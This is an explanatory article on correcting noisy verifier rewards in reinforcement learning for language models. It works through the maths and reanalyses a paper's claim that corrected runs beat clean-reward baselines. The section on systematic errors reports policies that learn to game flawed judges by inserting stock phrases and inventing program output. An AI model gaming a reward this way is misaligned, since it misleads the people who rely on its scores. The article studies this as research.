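# Correcting noisy rewards and generalisation in reinforcement learning from feedback

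## Noisy rewards, their correction, and the meaning of generalisation

Reinforcement learning from feedback is a stage in training language models. The model writes responses to prompts, each response receives a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from a human rater, a reward model (a second model that imitates human ratings), or a program that compares the response with a known answer. When an automatic check of correctness supplies the reward, as in mathematics and programming, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the program or model that does the checking is called the verifier.

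All these scorers make mistakes. An answer checker may reject "0.5" because its key has "1/2", a reward model may accept a fluent but wrong solution, and a rater may prefer the worse of two answers. One remedy, statistical correction, is to estimate how often the scorer errs in each direction, then transform the rewards so that, averaged over the errors, they equal those of an error-free scorer. This does not identify which individual rewards were wrong.

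A corrected run should therefore at best match a run trained on clean, error-free rewards, since the correction is designed only to reproduce those rewards on average. In some published results, however, the corrected run does better. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, were surprised to find that corrected agents in some games and control tasks collected more reward than agents trained on the true rewards. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, report that a small language model trained with the correction beat its clean-reward baseline on school mathematics, and suggest that the correction improves generalisation. Judging such a claim requires some of the mathematics of the correction and a stricter definition of generalisation than the usual one.

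### How rewards train a policy

Researchers call the model under training the policy: for every prompt it assigns a probability to each possible response. A policy-gradient method samples a response, computes the small change to the model's parameters that would make this response more probable, and multiplies the change by the reward. Write G for the change (formally, the gradient of the logarithm of the response's probability) and r* for the clean reward, which in the binary case is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. The average update is then

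E[ r* · G ]

where E stands for the average over responses sampled from the policy.

G averages to zero over the policy's own responses, because probabilities add up to one and making some responses more likely makes others less likely. Adding the same constant to every reward therefore does not change the average update. Practitioners subtract a baseline from the reward, usually the typical reward for the prompt, to reduce random variation in the updates without changing their average. The result is called the advantage, and it determines how strongly an update raises or lowers the probability of a response.

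GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward as a baseline, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues use groups of five, and Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use groups of eight in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Dr.GRPO ("GRPO done right") also subtracts the mean but omits the division and a correction for length. If two responses in a group of eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so Dr.GRPO gives each right response an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, while GRPO gives 1.73 and −0.58. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to that update.

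The last term in the objective is a penalty on the distance between the policy and the model from which training started. The distance is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their response probabilities, and a coefficient β, the KL weight, sets the strength of the penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues set β to 0.01, and Cai and colleagues set it to 0.001. Training trades reward against this penalty, so the final policy depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order.

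### Where reward errors come from

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and traced the errors to four sources. The reference answer may be wrong, as are 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. The software that extracts and normalises the final answer may garble it. The checker, test suite or judge may itself be faulty. The policy may also have enough access to tamper with the check.

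The false-positive rate ρ+ is the probability that a wrong response earns a reward, and the false-negative rate ρ− is the probability that a correct response does not. (Cai and colleagues write these rates as ρ0 and ρ1.) Rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct responses, while language models acting as judges err mostly by accepting wrong ones. Some judges even approve a response consisting of a single colon. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi cite ρ− = 10.4% and no false positives for a rule-based checker, compared with ρ+ = 33.6% and ρ− = 16.2% for a language-model verifier.

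Their survey also reports an audit of 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected, of which 38.5% were in fact right. This figure is a share of the rejections, though it is easy to misread as an error rate. Calculating ρ− would also require the number of right responses the checker had accepted, and ρ− could be far below 38.5% if most of the policy's responses were right.

### Random flips and systematic errors

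The two rates don't describe how the errors are distributed, and most of what follows depends on that distribution. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest definitions. Errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and not on the question or the wording of the response. In the usual model, the verifier flips the reward of a correct response with probability ρ− and that of an incorrect response with probability ρ+, independently each time, and both probabilities stay constant throughout training.

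A systematic error is a function of the question and the response. For example, a verifier might always reject a certain number format, always accept answers close to the true value, or always follow a mistaken answer key. Sampling the question again repeats the mistake. The error rates can also change during training, because the policy may learn to avoid responses the verifier wrongly rejects or to produce ones it wrongly accepts.

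Real verifiers' errors tend to be systematic. For example, Gupta and Joshi find that the failures of rule-based checkers correlate within a group of eight responses to one prompt (an intraclass correlation of 0.53, where 0 means no relation), though they add that shared difficulty may explain part of this. The theory of correction still assumes random errors, mainly because that makes the algebra tractable.

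### The corrected reward

Under random flips a right response earns a reward with probability 1 − ρ−, and a wrong one with probability ρ+. A single formula covers both cases:

average observed reward = ρ+ + c · r*, with c = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

The signal factor c is the difference between the two probabilities. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to correctness. (Statisticians know it as Youden's index, J.) Solving the formula for r* suggests a replacement for the observed reward:

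corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ+) / c

Its average over the flips is (ρ+ + c · r* − ρ+) / c = r*. The idea comes from supervised learning, where Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues showed in 2013 how to train a classifier on mislabelled examples as if the labels were clean, if the error rates are known. Wang and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning, and El Mansouri and colleagues applied it to GRPO and Dr.GRPO.

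With ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, the signal factor is 0.7. An observed reward of 1 becomes 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.286, and an observed reward of 0 becomes −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.143. A right response receives 1.286 80% of the time and −0.143 20% of the time, which averages to exactly 1. A wrong response receives them 10% and 90% of the time, which averages to exactly 0. The corrected rewards therefore match the true rewards only on average over many responses, not for any single response.

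That is where the cost lies. A clean reward for a right response is always 1 and has no variance at all. The corrected reward for a right response has a variance of ρ−(1 − ρ−)/c², here 0.327, and for a wrong response ρ+(1 − ρ+)/c², here 0.184. On a prompt that the policy gets right half the time, the total variance of the reward about doubles, from 0.25 under clean rewards to 0.505. Heavier noise drives it up quickly, because c enters squared. The formulas give these values for four of the noise levels that El Mansouri and colleagues tried:

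| ρ+ | ρ− | c | Observed 1 becomes | Observed 0 becomes | Variance, right response | Variance, wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.286 | −0.143 | 0.327 | 0.184 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.333 | −1 | 2.667 | 2.333 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6 | −4 | 25 | 24 |

Wang and colleagues show that, for a simple algorithm that learns a table of action values, the upper bound on the number of samples needed grows with 1/c². Compared with c = 1, the bound is about twice as large at c = 0.7 and a hundred times as large at c = 0.1. In theory, then, the corrected run gets the same average signal as the clean one but with more noise, so the algebra gives no reason to expect it to do better.

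All this assumes that the rates are known. In practice someone has to estimate them, and underestimating c inflates every corrected reward. Cai and colleagues test this correction alongside a forward correction, which gives every rewarded response one fixed weight and every unrewarded response another, and needs only ρ−.

### What random flips do to an uncorrected run

Suppose nobody corrects anything and the policy trains on the observed rewards as they come. Because the flips ignore the content of the response, the average update is

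E[ observed · G ] = c · E[ r* · G ] + ρ+ · E[ G ] = c · E[ r* · G ]

The second term drops out because G averages to zero. So the uncorrected update points, on average, in the same direction as the clean one, but is shorter, scaled by the factor c. El Mansouri and colleagues prove this for Dr.GRPO, and Cai and colleagues show that subtracting the group mean does not change the average direction. The subtraction only shortens the average update, to 7/8 of its length for a group of eight, in both clean and noisy runs.

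In Dr.GRPO, subtracting the group mean removes the constant ρ+, so the correction only divides by c. Every advantage in the corrected run is the uncorrected advantage times 1/c, about 1.43 in the worked example. This scales signal and noise equally, so their ratio stays the same. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction of Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in learning rate, which seems fair for random flips.

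The reward's smaller scale still matters, though, because the KL penalty does not shrink with it. An uncorrected run that weighs c times the clean reward against β times the penalty is in effect a clean run with a KL weight of β/c. At β = 0.01 and c = 0.7, the effective weight is 0.014; at c = 0.1 it is 0.1, ten times what the experimenter chose. El Mansouri and colleagues prove for GRPO that, with β fixed, the uncorrected run settles at a strictly lower success rate than the clean one, however long it trains. Gupta and Joshi similarly qualify the common claim that random noise only slows learning. The claim holds without regularisation and with enough training time, but under a KL penalty or a fixed budget, noise also lowers the final accuracy.

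GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds two complications. First, it undoes the correction. The corrected reward is a shifted and rescaled copy of the observed one, and standardising the group removes both the shift and the scaling, so the "corrected" run becomes the uncorrected run. Both papers had to replace the usual divisor for this reason. Second, it changes the direction of the update over a batch of prompts. For each prompt the average update still points in the clean direction, but it is now scaled by c times the ratio of the clean to the noisy standard deviation, which depends on how hard the prompt is. With ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, this factor is 0.70 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time, 0.56 for one it solves 10% of the time and 0.47 for one it solves 90% of the time. The batch update therefore gives relatively more weight to prompts of medium difficulty than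 the clean update does.

The sign of c matters more than any of this. Gupta and Joshi summarise an analysis by Rad and colleagues (2026) in which policies learn when c is positive, drift when it is zero and collapse when it is negative. Experiments on code generation mostly support this, but they also show that results depend on more than c. At c = 0.3, a run with mostly false negative errors reached 16.0 and one with mostly false positives reached 14.6, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. The policy matters as well. In other experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the experimenters flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when they flipped 30%, even though c was 0.4, well above zero.

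### When errors depend on the question or the response

The argument above assumed that the error rates are the same for every question and that the flip is independent of what the response says. If the error rates differ, each question has its own signal factor. Suppose half the questions have a perfect verifier and the other half have one with c = 0.4. The average is 0.7, and a correction with average rates divides everything by 0.7. The reliable questions then count 1.43 times as much as they should, and the unreliable ones 0.57 times. The update still pushes the right way on each question, but the questions are weighted wrongly. If a question's answer key is wrong, the verifier rejects every right response, so ρ− is 1 and the signal factor for that question is −ρ+, which is zero or negative. The update for that question then vanishes or pushes the wrong way, and sampling more responses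 does not correct it.

The problem is worse when the second assumption fails. Suppose a judge is flawless except that it accepts any response containing a certain stock phrase, and that one in ten of the policy's wrong responses contains it. Then ρ+ is 0.1, ρ− is 0 and c is 0.9. The correction turns an observed 1 into 1 and an observed 0 into −0.111, so the rewards for wrong responses average exactly zero, as they should in theory. But each wrong response with the phrase still receives a full reward of 1, while those without it receive a small penalty, so the policy learns to use the phrase. As it does, ρ+ rises above the estimate of 0.1, and the corrected rewards for wrong responses no longer average zero.

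Cai and colleagues give the general form of this leftover as the covariance between the verifier's verdict and G among equally correct responses. It measures how much the verifier's errors favour some ways of writing over others. Random flips have no such covariance. A correction based on two average rates cannot remove it, and dividing by c makes it larger.

The best-controlled evidence on how much harm noisy rewards do comes from Egashira and colleagues. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add several decimal numbers, a task for which a perfect verifier is easy to write, with errors deliberately added to the verifier. Moderate random flips delayed learning but left final accuracy about the same. Systematic false negatives, where the verifier rejected correct answers in one common format, had the same effect, because the policies stopped using that format and then learned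 normally. But learning stalled under systematic false positives. When the verifier accepted answers that were close but wrong, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, and almost every response earned a reward.

Gupta and Joshi report that rewarding any response containing the word "Certainly" also left the policy on a plateau, solving 64.3% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. Rewarding the word "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%. Along with using the word, the policy learned to write Python-like code and then invent the program's output. False positives were rare at the start of that run, so neither the initial ρ+ nor c predicted the drop.

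These were planted errors on a toy task, and natural ones can be milder. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined code training in which weak unit tests let some wrong programs through. The leak did not spread as training went on, and accuracy on held-out problems stayed within a margin the study had fixed in advance. But close to half of the leaked reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks identifiable beforehand. So systematic errors need not ruin a run, but they do break the derivation, and the corrected reward is then no longer guaranteed to stand in for the clean one.

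### What counts as generalisation

Machine-learning researchers use "generalisation" for at least three quantities, which can change independently. In all of them, accuracy is defined by the clean reward, because the observed reward can misstate it. For example, a policy that is right 80% of the time has an average observed reward of only 0.66 when ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2.

Generalisation most commonly means accuracy on unseen problems of the same kind. GSM8K, a collection of school word problems that El Mansouri and colleagues use, has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. A policy's accuracy on the test problems, after training only on the training problems, measures generalisation in this sense.

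A more demanding sense of generalisation is accuracy on other kinds of task. Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics and tested it on four general benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the model scored 73.9% before training, 73.9% after training on clean rewards, and 43.9% after training on uncorrected noisy rewards. Both runs with corrected rewards stayed within 0.3 points of the clean run on all four benchmarks. The table has no error bars, so the order of those three runs means little, but a 30-point loss is unlikely to be due to chance. The loss also shows that noise in mathematics rewards can damage abilities that a mathematics test doesn't measure.

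The third sense is the gap between training and test accuracy. A large gap means that the policy has learned things about the training problems that do not carry over to new ones, in the extreme case their answers. The explanation offered for corrected runs that beat clean ones is regularisation, which is a claim about this gap: something in the training procedure limits how closely the policy fits the training problems, and this improves its accuracy on unseen ones. Measuring the gap requires scoring the finished policy on the training problems again. Accuracy recorded during training is not a substitute if the run passes through the data only once, as in the experiments of Cai and colleagues and of Egashira and colleagues, because the policy has not yet trained on each problem when its answer is scored.

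A test score alone cannot show whether a corrected run beat clean rewards through better optimisation or through regularisation. In an invented example, a clean-reward baseline finishes at 80% on its training problems and 66% on the test problems, a gap of 14 points, while a corrected run finishes at 71% on the test, five points higher. If the corrected run reached 85% on the training problems, its gap is also 14 points and it simply optimised better, getting further towards the same goal in the same number of steps, perhaps because the baseline had an unsuitable KL weight or learning rate. If it reached only 75% on the training problems, the gap has narrowed to 4 points, and regularisation becomes a serious candidate.

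## Noise-corrected GRPO and the run that beat its clean-reward baseline

El Mansouri and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on clean rewards, and it solved 65.69% of the GSM8K test problems. When they trained it on randomly flipped rewards with the statistical correction, it solved 71.04%. Their paper first circulated in October 2025 and appeared at ICML in 2026.

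In the conference abstract, El Mansouri and colleagues compare corrected runs with uncorrected runs that use the same reward models, and report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. They mention the win over clean rewards only in the body of the paper, where they suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, "improving generalization beyond the ideal noiseless case". Whether the result supports this depends on what the correction changes in practice and on how much the final scores of two runs with the same settings can differ.

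### Estimating the error rates

The method first estimates the reward model's ρ+ and ρ−. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training data with its reference solutions and spoil half of those solutions by changing numbers in the mathematics and adding bugs to the programs. The reward model then gives every solution a continuous score, which is converted to a reward of 1 if positive and 0 if negative. The share of spoiled solutions that receive a 1 estimates ρ+, and the share of intact solutions that receive a 0 estimates ρ−.

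On GSM8K this gives about 747 solutions of each kind. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the estimated signal factor is then within 0.108 of the true one, with 95% confidence. Their two mathematics reward models have estimated factors of 0.46 and 0.588, so the relative errors are at most 23.5% and 18.4%. The bound is conservative, since the usual binomial formula gives a margin of about 0.045 for the noisier model.

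A more serious worry is that these solutions may not resemble what the policy writes. A reference solution with one altered number looks little like a small language model's mistakes, and a reward model could easily catch one kind of error and miss the other. The method also fixes one pair of rates for all questions before training, although the policy's responses change as it trains. El Mansouri and colleagues leave rates that vary by question to future work. These problems don't affect their experiments with planted errors, where they set the rates themselves.

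Training then uses the rest of the data, with the corrected reward in place of the observed one.

### Why GRPO cancels a plain correction

GRPO's division by the standard deviation undoes the correction. Suppose two responses in a group of five receive a reward of 1 and the other three receive 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so GRPO gives the rewarded responses an advantage of 0.6 / 0.49 = 1.22 and the others −0.82. With ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, the correction turns the rewards into 1.286 and −0.143, which have a mean of 0.429 and a standard deviation of 0.70. The rewarded responses then have an advantage of 0.857 / 0.70 = 1.22 and the others −0.82, the same as before the correction.

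The same happens in every group, because ρ+ drops out with the mean and c cancels:

[(observed − mean) / c] / [standard deviation / c] = (observed − mean) / standard deviation

The noise still affects GRPO through the divisor, a result that Rad, Filom and colleagues derived independently in *Rate or Fate?* (2026). El Mansouri and colleagues want to divide the corrected rewards by the standard deviation that clean rewards would have had. Since nobody observes it, they estimate it. Part of the variance of the corrected rewards comes from real differences between right and wrong responses and the rest comes from flips. The error rates determine the second part, so subtracting it leaves an estimate of the first:

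Z = variance of corrected rewards − m · ρ−(1 − ρ−)/c² − (1 − m) · ρ+(1 − ρ+)/c²

Here m is the group's mean corrected reward, which estimates the share of right responses. The algorithm divides by the square root of Z.

Z approaches the clean variance in a very large group, but these groups have only five responses. Unless all its rewards agree, a group has between one and four rewarded responses. The GRPO experiment with planted errors used ρ+ = 0.2 and ρ− = 0.1. The formula implies that, at these rates, the adjusted correction multiplies the ordinary GRPO advantages by 2.24 when one response is rewarded, 1.37 when two are, 1.29 when three are and 1.41 when four are. It therefore enlarges every advantage, most of all in groups with a single reward. These are also the groups where the reward is most likely to be an error, because at ρ+ = 0.2 five wrong responses receive an average of one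 reward in total.

The estimate, Z, can be negative. At the rates of the noisier mathematics reward model (0.216 and 0.324), it is −0.15 whenever four of the five responses earn a reward. The algorithm then substitutes a small positive constant, which alone determines how much the group counts in the update. El Mansouri and colleagues do not report its value. They describe the result as an approximation that improves as Z becomes more precise, and with groups of five it must be rough.

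### Seventeen comparisons with planted errors

In their first set of experiments, El Mansouri and colleagues started from clean rewards and flipped them at fixed rates, so the theory's assumptions held exactly. For GSM8K, they report training for ten epochs (passes through the training data) with the AdamW optimiser, a KL weight of 0.01 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. They scored the trained policies against the true answers. The last column of the table shows the difference between the corrected run and its clean-reward baseline, in percentage points.

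| Task and algorithm | Model | ρ+, ρ− | Clean | Uncorrected | Corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Dr.GRPO | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.05, 0.15 | 74.33 | 71.11 | 71.78 | −2.55 |
| | | 0.1, 0.2 | 74.33 | 69.40 | 71.17 | −3.16 |
| | | 0.2, 0.3 | 74.33 | 65.92 | 70.58 | −3.75 |
| | | 0.3, 0.4 | 74.33 | 62.21 | 68.31 | −6.02 |
| | | 0.4, 0.5 | 74.33 | 48.38 | 56.34 | −17.99 |
| GSM8K, Dr.GRPO | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.05, 0.15 | 65.69 | 60.11 | 70.55 | +4.86 |
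| | | 0.1, 0.2 | 65.69 | 59.84 | 71.04 | +5.35 |
| | | 0.2, 0.3 | 65.69 | 52.99 | 68.51 | +2.82 |
| | | 0.3, 0.4 | 65.69 | 50.18 | 54.66 | −11.03 |
| | | 0.4, 0.5 | 65.69 | 34.98 | 38.53 | −27.16 |
| MATH, Dr.GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.1, 0.2 | 48.93 | 39.70 | 43.32 | −5.61 |
| | | 0.3, 0.4 | 48.93 | 34.24 | 39.13 | −9.80 |
| MATH, Dr.GRPO | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1, 0.2 | 52.76 | 51.01 | 51.70 | −1.06 |
| | | 0.3, 0.4 | 52.76 | 52.56 | 53.02 | +0.26 |
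| MATH, Dr.GRPO | Qwen3-4B | 0.1, 0.2 | 52.24 | 39.49 | 45.16 | −7.08 |
| | | 0.3, 0.4 | 52.24 | 24.87 | 31.58 | −20.66 |
| GSM8K, GRPO | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2, 0.1 | 78.38 | 75.73 | 77.88 | −0.50 |

The corrected run beat the uncorrected one in all 17 comparisons, which is good evidence that the method helps. It beat the clean-reward baseline in four. The median corrected run finished 3.75 points below its clean-reward baseline, about what one would expect if the method reproduces the clean signal on average but adds random variation.

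Three of the four wins are from Llama-3.2-1B, and all three are measured against the same single clean-reward run, which scored 65.69%. If that run scored low by chance, its low score would explain all three wins, so they are much weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

The fourth win, by Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, is a lead of 0.26 points. All five runs of that model scored within about two points of each other, and the runs with heavier noise scored higher than those with lighter noise, both with and without the correction. There is no obvious reason why more errors should help in both cases, so differences of about a point between these runs are probably due to chance.

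As the theory would suggest, every corrected Qwen3-0.6B run scored below the clean one, and the gap grew with the noise. The Llama-3.2-1B results are stranger, because the corrected runs stayed near 70% at the three lowest noise levels and then dropped by 14 points at the next.

### Real reward models

El Mansouri and colleagues then replaced the planted errors with those of existing reward models. For GSM8K they used an 8-billion-parameter RLHFlow model (ρ+ = 0.216, ρ− = 0.324) and NVIDIA's AceMath-7B-RM (0.020 and 0.392). For APPS, a collection of programming problems, they used RM-Mistral-7B (0.53 and 0.233), which accepted more than half of the spoiled programs.

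| Task and algorithm | Model | Reward model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Dr.GRPO | Qwen3-0.6B | RLHFlow | 72.61 | 74.88 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath | 70.90 | 73.20 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | RLHFlow | 63.98 | 68.50 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath | 52.52 | 59.21 |
| GSM8K, GRPO | Qwen3-0.6B | RLHFlow | 76.47 | 79.12 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath | 72.37 | 75.18 |
| APPS, Dr.GRPO | Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral | 9.01 | 10.50 |
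| | Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral | 8.55 | 8.68 |

Again, every corrected run scored higher than its uncorrected counterpart. The gains range from 6.69 points for Llama-3.2-1B with AceMath down to 0.13 for the same model on APPS, or about five of the 3,765 test problems.

These experiments include no clean-reward runs, so they don't directly compare corrected runs with clean ones. A rough comparison is possible on GSM8K because the experiments with planted errors include clean runs of the same models with the same algorithms. Three of the six corrected runs scored higher than the clean runs: 68.50% against 65.69%, 74.88% against 74.33%, and 79.12% against 78.38%. All three used the RLHFlow model, which rejected about a third of the correct solutions in the calibration set, so its rewards are unlikely to be better for training than the answer key. The two smaller leads could be chance. The largest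 is over the same Llama baseline as before, which suggests that baseline is low.

The estimated rates were also a poor predictor of which reward model would work better. AceMath has the higher signal factor (0.588 against 0.46), so under random flips it should have trained better policies, but it trained worse ones in every pairing, with and without the correction. The rates were measured on reference solutions and spoiled copies, and may not apply to the policies' own responses. AceMath's errors may also be systematic, in which case c is a poor measure of their effect.

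### What the correction changes in Dr.GRPO

All four wins over clean rewards came from Dr.GRPO, where the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/c. El Mansouri and colleagues do not consider how their optimiser handles this scaling, but it can be worked out from their equations and published settings.

Write R for the reward part of the uncorrected objective and K for the KL penalty. The corrected run maximises

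R/c − β · K = (1/c) · (R − cβ · K)

This is the uncorrected objective with the KL weight reduced from β to cβ and the whole expression multiplied by 1/c. At ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, the KL weight falls from 0.01 to 0.007 and the multiplier is 1.43.

AdamW removes that factor. For each parameter, it keeps a running average of the gradient and divides it by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. If every gradient is 1.43 times as large, so is the divisor, and the step stays the same. The cancellation is not quite exact, because the training code caps the overall size of the gradient at 1.0 before passing it to AdamW, and AdamW adds a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. On the same rewards, the corrected run is equivalent to an uncorrected run with a KL weight of 0.007, a gradient cap of 0.7 and a tiny constant 0.7 times its usual size. AdamW applies weight decay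 (a slight shrinking of the parameters) separately from the gradient, so the factor doesn't affect it.

In this setting, the correction is nearly equivalent to lowering the KL weight. The equivalent weights for the five GSM8K noise levels are 0.008, 0.007, 0.005, 0.003 and 0.001. ρ+ and ρ− affect the correction only through c, and errors in estimating them do limited harm. For the RLHFlow model, the equivalent KL weight is 0.0046. Even at the edges of the 95% bound, the ideal weight would be 0.0035 or 0.0057.

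This makes the gap between the corrected and uncorrected Llama runs hard to explain. At ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2 the gap is 11.2 points, although the two runs had equally noisy rewards and in theory differed only in the KL weight and the gradient cap. A change equivalent to lowering the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.008 came with a gain of 10.4 points at the lightest noise level, while the equivalent of a tenfold reduction came with a gain of 3.6 points at the heaviest. For Qwen3-0.6B, the gains at least rise as the equivalent KL weight falls, from 0.7 points to 1.8, 4.7, 6.1 and 8.0.

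So weak a penalty is unlikely to have lowered accuracy by 11 points. A standard result for KL-penalised rewards gives the policy that training would reach if it could adjust each question's responses freely and run as long as necessary. A corrected run would multiply the starting model's odds of a right response by e^(1/β), and an uncorrected run would multiply them by e^(c/β). With β = 0.01 and c = 0.7, these multipliers are e^100 and e^70, and both put the success rate at practically 100% on any question the starting model has a reasonable chance of solving. Even at c = 0.1, a question that the starting model solves 30% of the time would reach 99.99%. El Mansouri and colleagues' proof that noise lowers the final success rate in GRPO is sound, but with their KL weight the implied loss is far too small to show up in a table of accuracies.

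Real training doesn't get that far, because one network has to answer all the questions and training stops after ten epochs. The penalty could therefore still slow learning along the way. If it does, its effect should be weakest at the beginning, when the policy is identical to the reference model and both the penalty and its gradient are zero.

An ablation in the paper's appendix covers this early period, although El Mansouri and colleagues designed it to test whether clipping alone is enough to deal with noisy rewards. Clipping here means limiting how far an update can move the probability of a response, a common safeguard that they left out of their main experiments. They trained Llama-3.2-1B with Dr.GRPO for 50 steps under four clipping settings, two of them named after the training methods DAPO and PPO. Each cell gives the uncorrected score followed by the corrected one.

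| ρ+, ρ− | No clipping | DAPO | PPO | Tight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2 | 51.30, 58.01 | 57.40, 59.64 | 56.95, 60.95 | 50.29, 51.35 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 47.04, 52.78 | 52.80, 57.75 | 53.79, 58.81 | 43.59, 44.35 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 41.77, 47.40 | 47.75, 54.77 | 48.52, 56.18 | 34.36, 33.13 |

The corrected run won 11 of the 12 pairs, and El Mansouri and colleagues reasonably conclude that clipping does not replace the correction. The clipped objective also scales with the advantage, so the correction still multiplies by 1/c in every cell.

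But 50 steps is a small part of training, since ten epochs of GSM8K at 64 questions per batch come to about 1,170 updates. The KL penalty should hardly matter that early, and AdamW should take nearly the same steps in both runs. Yet without clipping, the corrected runs already lead by 5.6 to 6.7 points. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce 11 wins in 12, so something systematic probably separates the two kinds of run, and it is probably not the KL weight. It may be the gradient cap, though the cap makes a difference only if it takes effect at some steps and not at others. It may also be some feature of the code that the published equations leave out.

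The ablation also shows that this model is sensitive to ordinary settings. At the lightest noise level, the DAPO setting raised the uncorrected run from 51.30% to 57.40%, nearly as much as the correction did. At the two heavier levels, uncorrected runs with PPO clipping beat corrected runs without clipping. Scores on clean rewards can also vary, with Qwen3-0.6B reaching 74.33% with Dr.GRPO and 78.38% with GRPO. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation, which roughly doubles them or more. Under AdamW, this is similar to halving the KL weight, though it also changes how much each question counts.

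Either explanation makes the win over clean rewards less convincing. If the KL weight or the gradient cap did produce the 11 points, Llama-3.2-1B is extremely sensitive to those settings, and a clean-reward run with better values would probably also have scored well above 65.69%. If they did not, chance or some unreported difference can change a score substantially, and may also explain a 5-point lead over one baseline run. An uncorrected run with a KL weight of 0.007 and a gradient cap of 0.7 would help to decide between the two explanations, because the published equations imply that it should score about 71%.

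### Chance in the test set and in training

Part of the uncertainty in any score comes from the limited number of test problems. An accuracy of 65.69% on 1,319 problems has a standard error of √(0.6569 × 0.3431 / 1319), or 1.3 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points, or somewhat less when both policies answer the same problems. The 5.35-point lead is about three times the 1.8-point standard error, so the choice of test problems is unlikely to explain it.

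Training is also random. The policy samples different responses in each run, the reward flips fall on different ones, and small early differences can grow. El Mansouri and colleagues set the random seeds for data order and response sampling to 1, and they report no repeat runs. Fixing the seeds makes the random draws repeatable, but it still gives only one outcome. It also doesn't keep the responses in two runs the same once their parameters differ. Sometimes the same seed doesn't even reproduce the same run. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) warns of this for its own single-seed results, since without deterministic GPU routines a new run on another system may end with slightly different weights.

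Studies that did repeat their training give some idea of how much results vary between runs. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports GRPO results over three seeds, with standard deviations of 0.46 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.44 for a 7-billion-parameter one. *QLPO* (2026) reports 0.7 for Qwen2.5-3B. Both studies average over five or six benchmarks, which hides some of the variation on each. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.90 points for the average and 1.70 for MATH alone, using a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model close in size to the ones El Mansouri and colleagues used.

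Some set-ups vary much more between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs of one configuration for reasoning in Greek, with an estimated standard deviation of 4.4 points. Its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7, so three runs can reveal that variation is a problem but are too few to measure its size.

El Mansouri and colleagues' own results contain something close to a repeat. Because GRPO cancels a plain correction, a run with the plain correction and a run with none follow the same rule, apart from small constants. They report both for Qwen3-0.6B in three settings:

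| Source of errors | No correction | Plain correction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flips | 75.73 | 75.44 | −0.29 |
| RLHFlow | 76.47 | 72.82 | −3.65 |
| AceMath | 72.37 | 73.13 | +0.76 |

When the rewards were corrected without adjusting the variance, accuracy fell with only one of the two reward models, and by their own algebra that correction cannot have caused the fall. They nevertheless take the results as confirmation that it degrades performance. The fall could be due to chance, or to a difference in the data if the uncorrected run also trained on the fifth of the problems that the method sets aside. If the three differences are pure chance, they imply a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 5.7.

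If the true standard deviation of a single run's score is 1.5 to 1.7 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 to 2.4, and a lead of 5.35 points is a little over twice that. Such a lead would be fairly surprising in a single comparison chosen in advance, but less so as the largest lead among 17. If a single run's standard deviation were 4.4 points, the lead would be unremarkable, and if it were 0.5, chance would be a very poor explanation. The lead is hard to interpret because El Mansouri and colleagues did not measure the spread for Llama-3.2-1B under Dr.GRPO.

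### The regularisation claim

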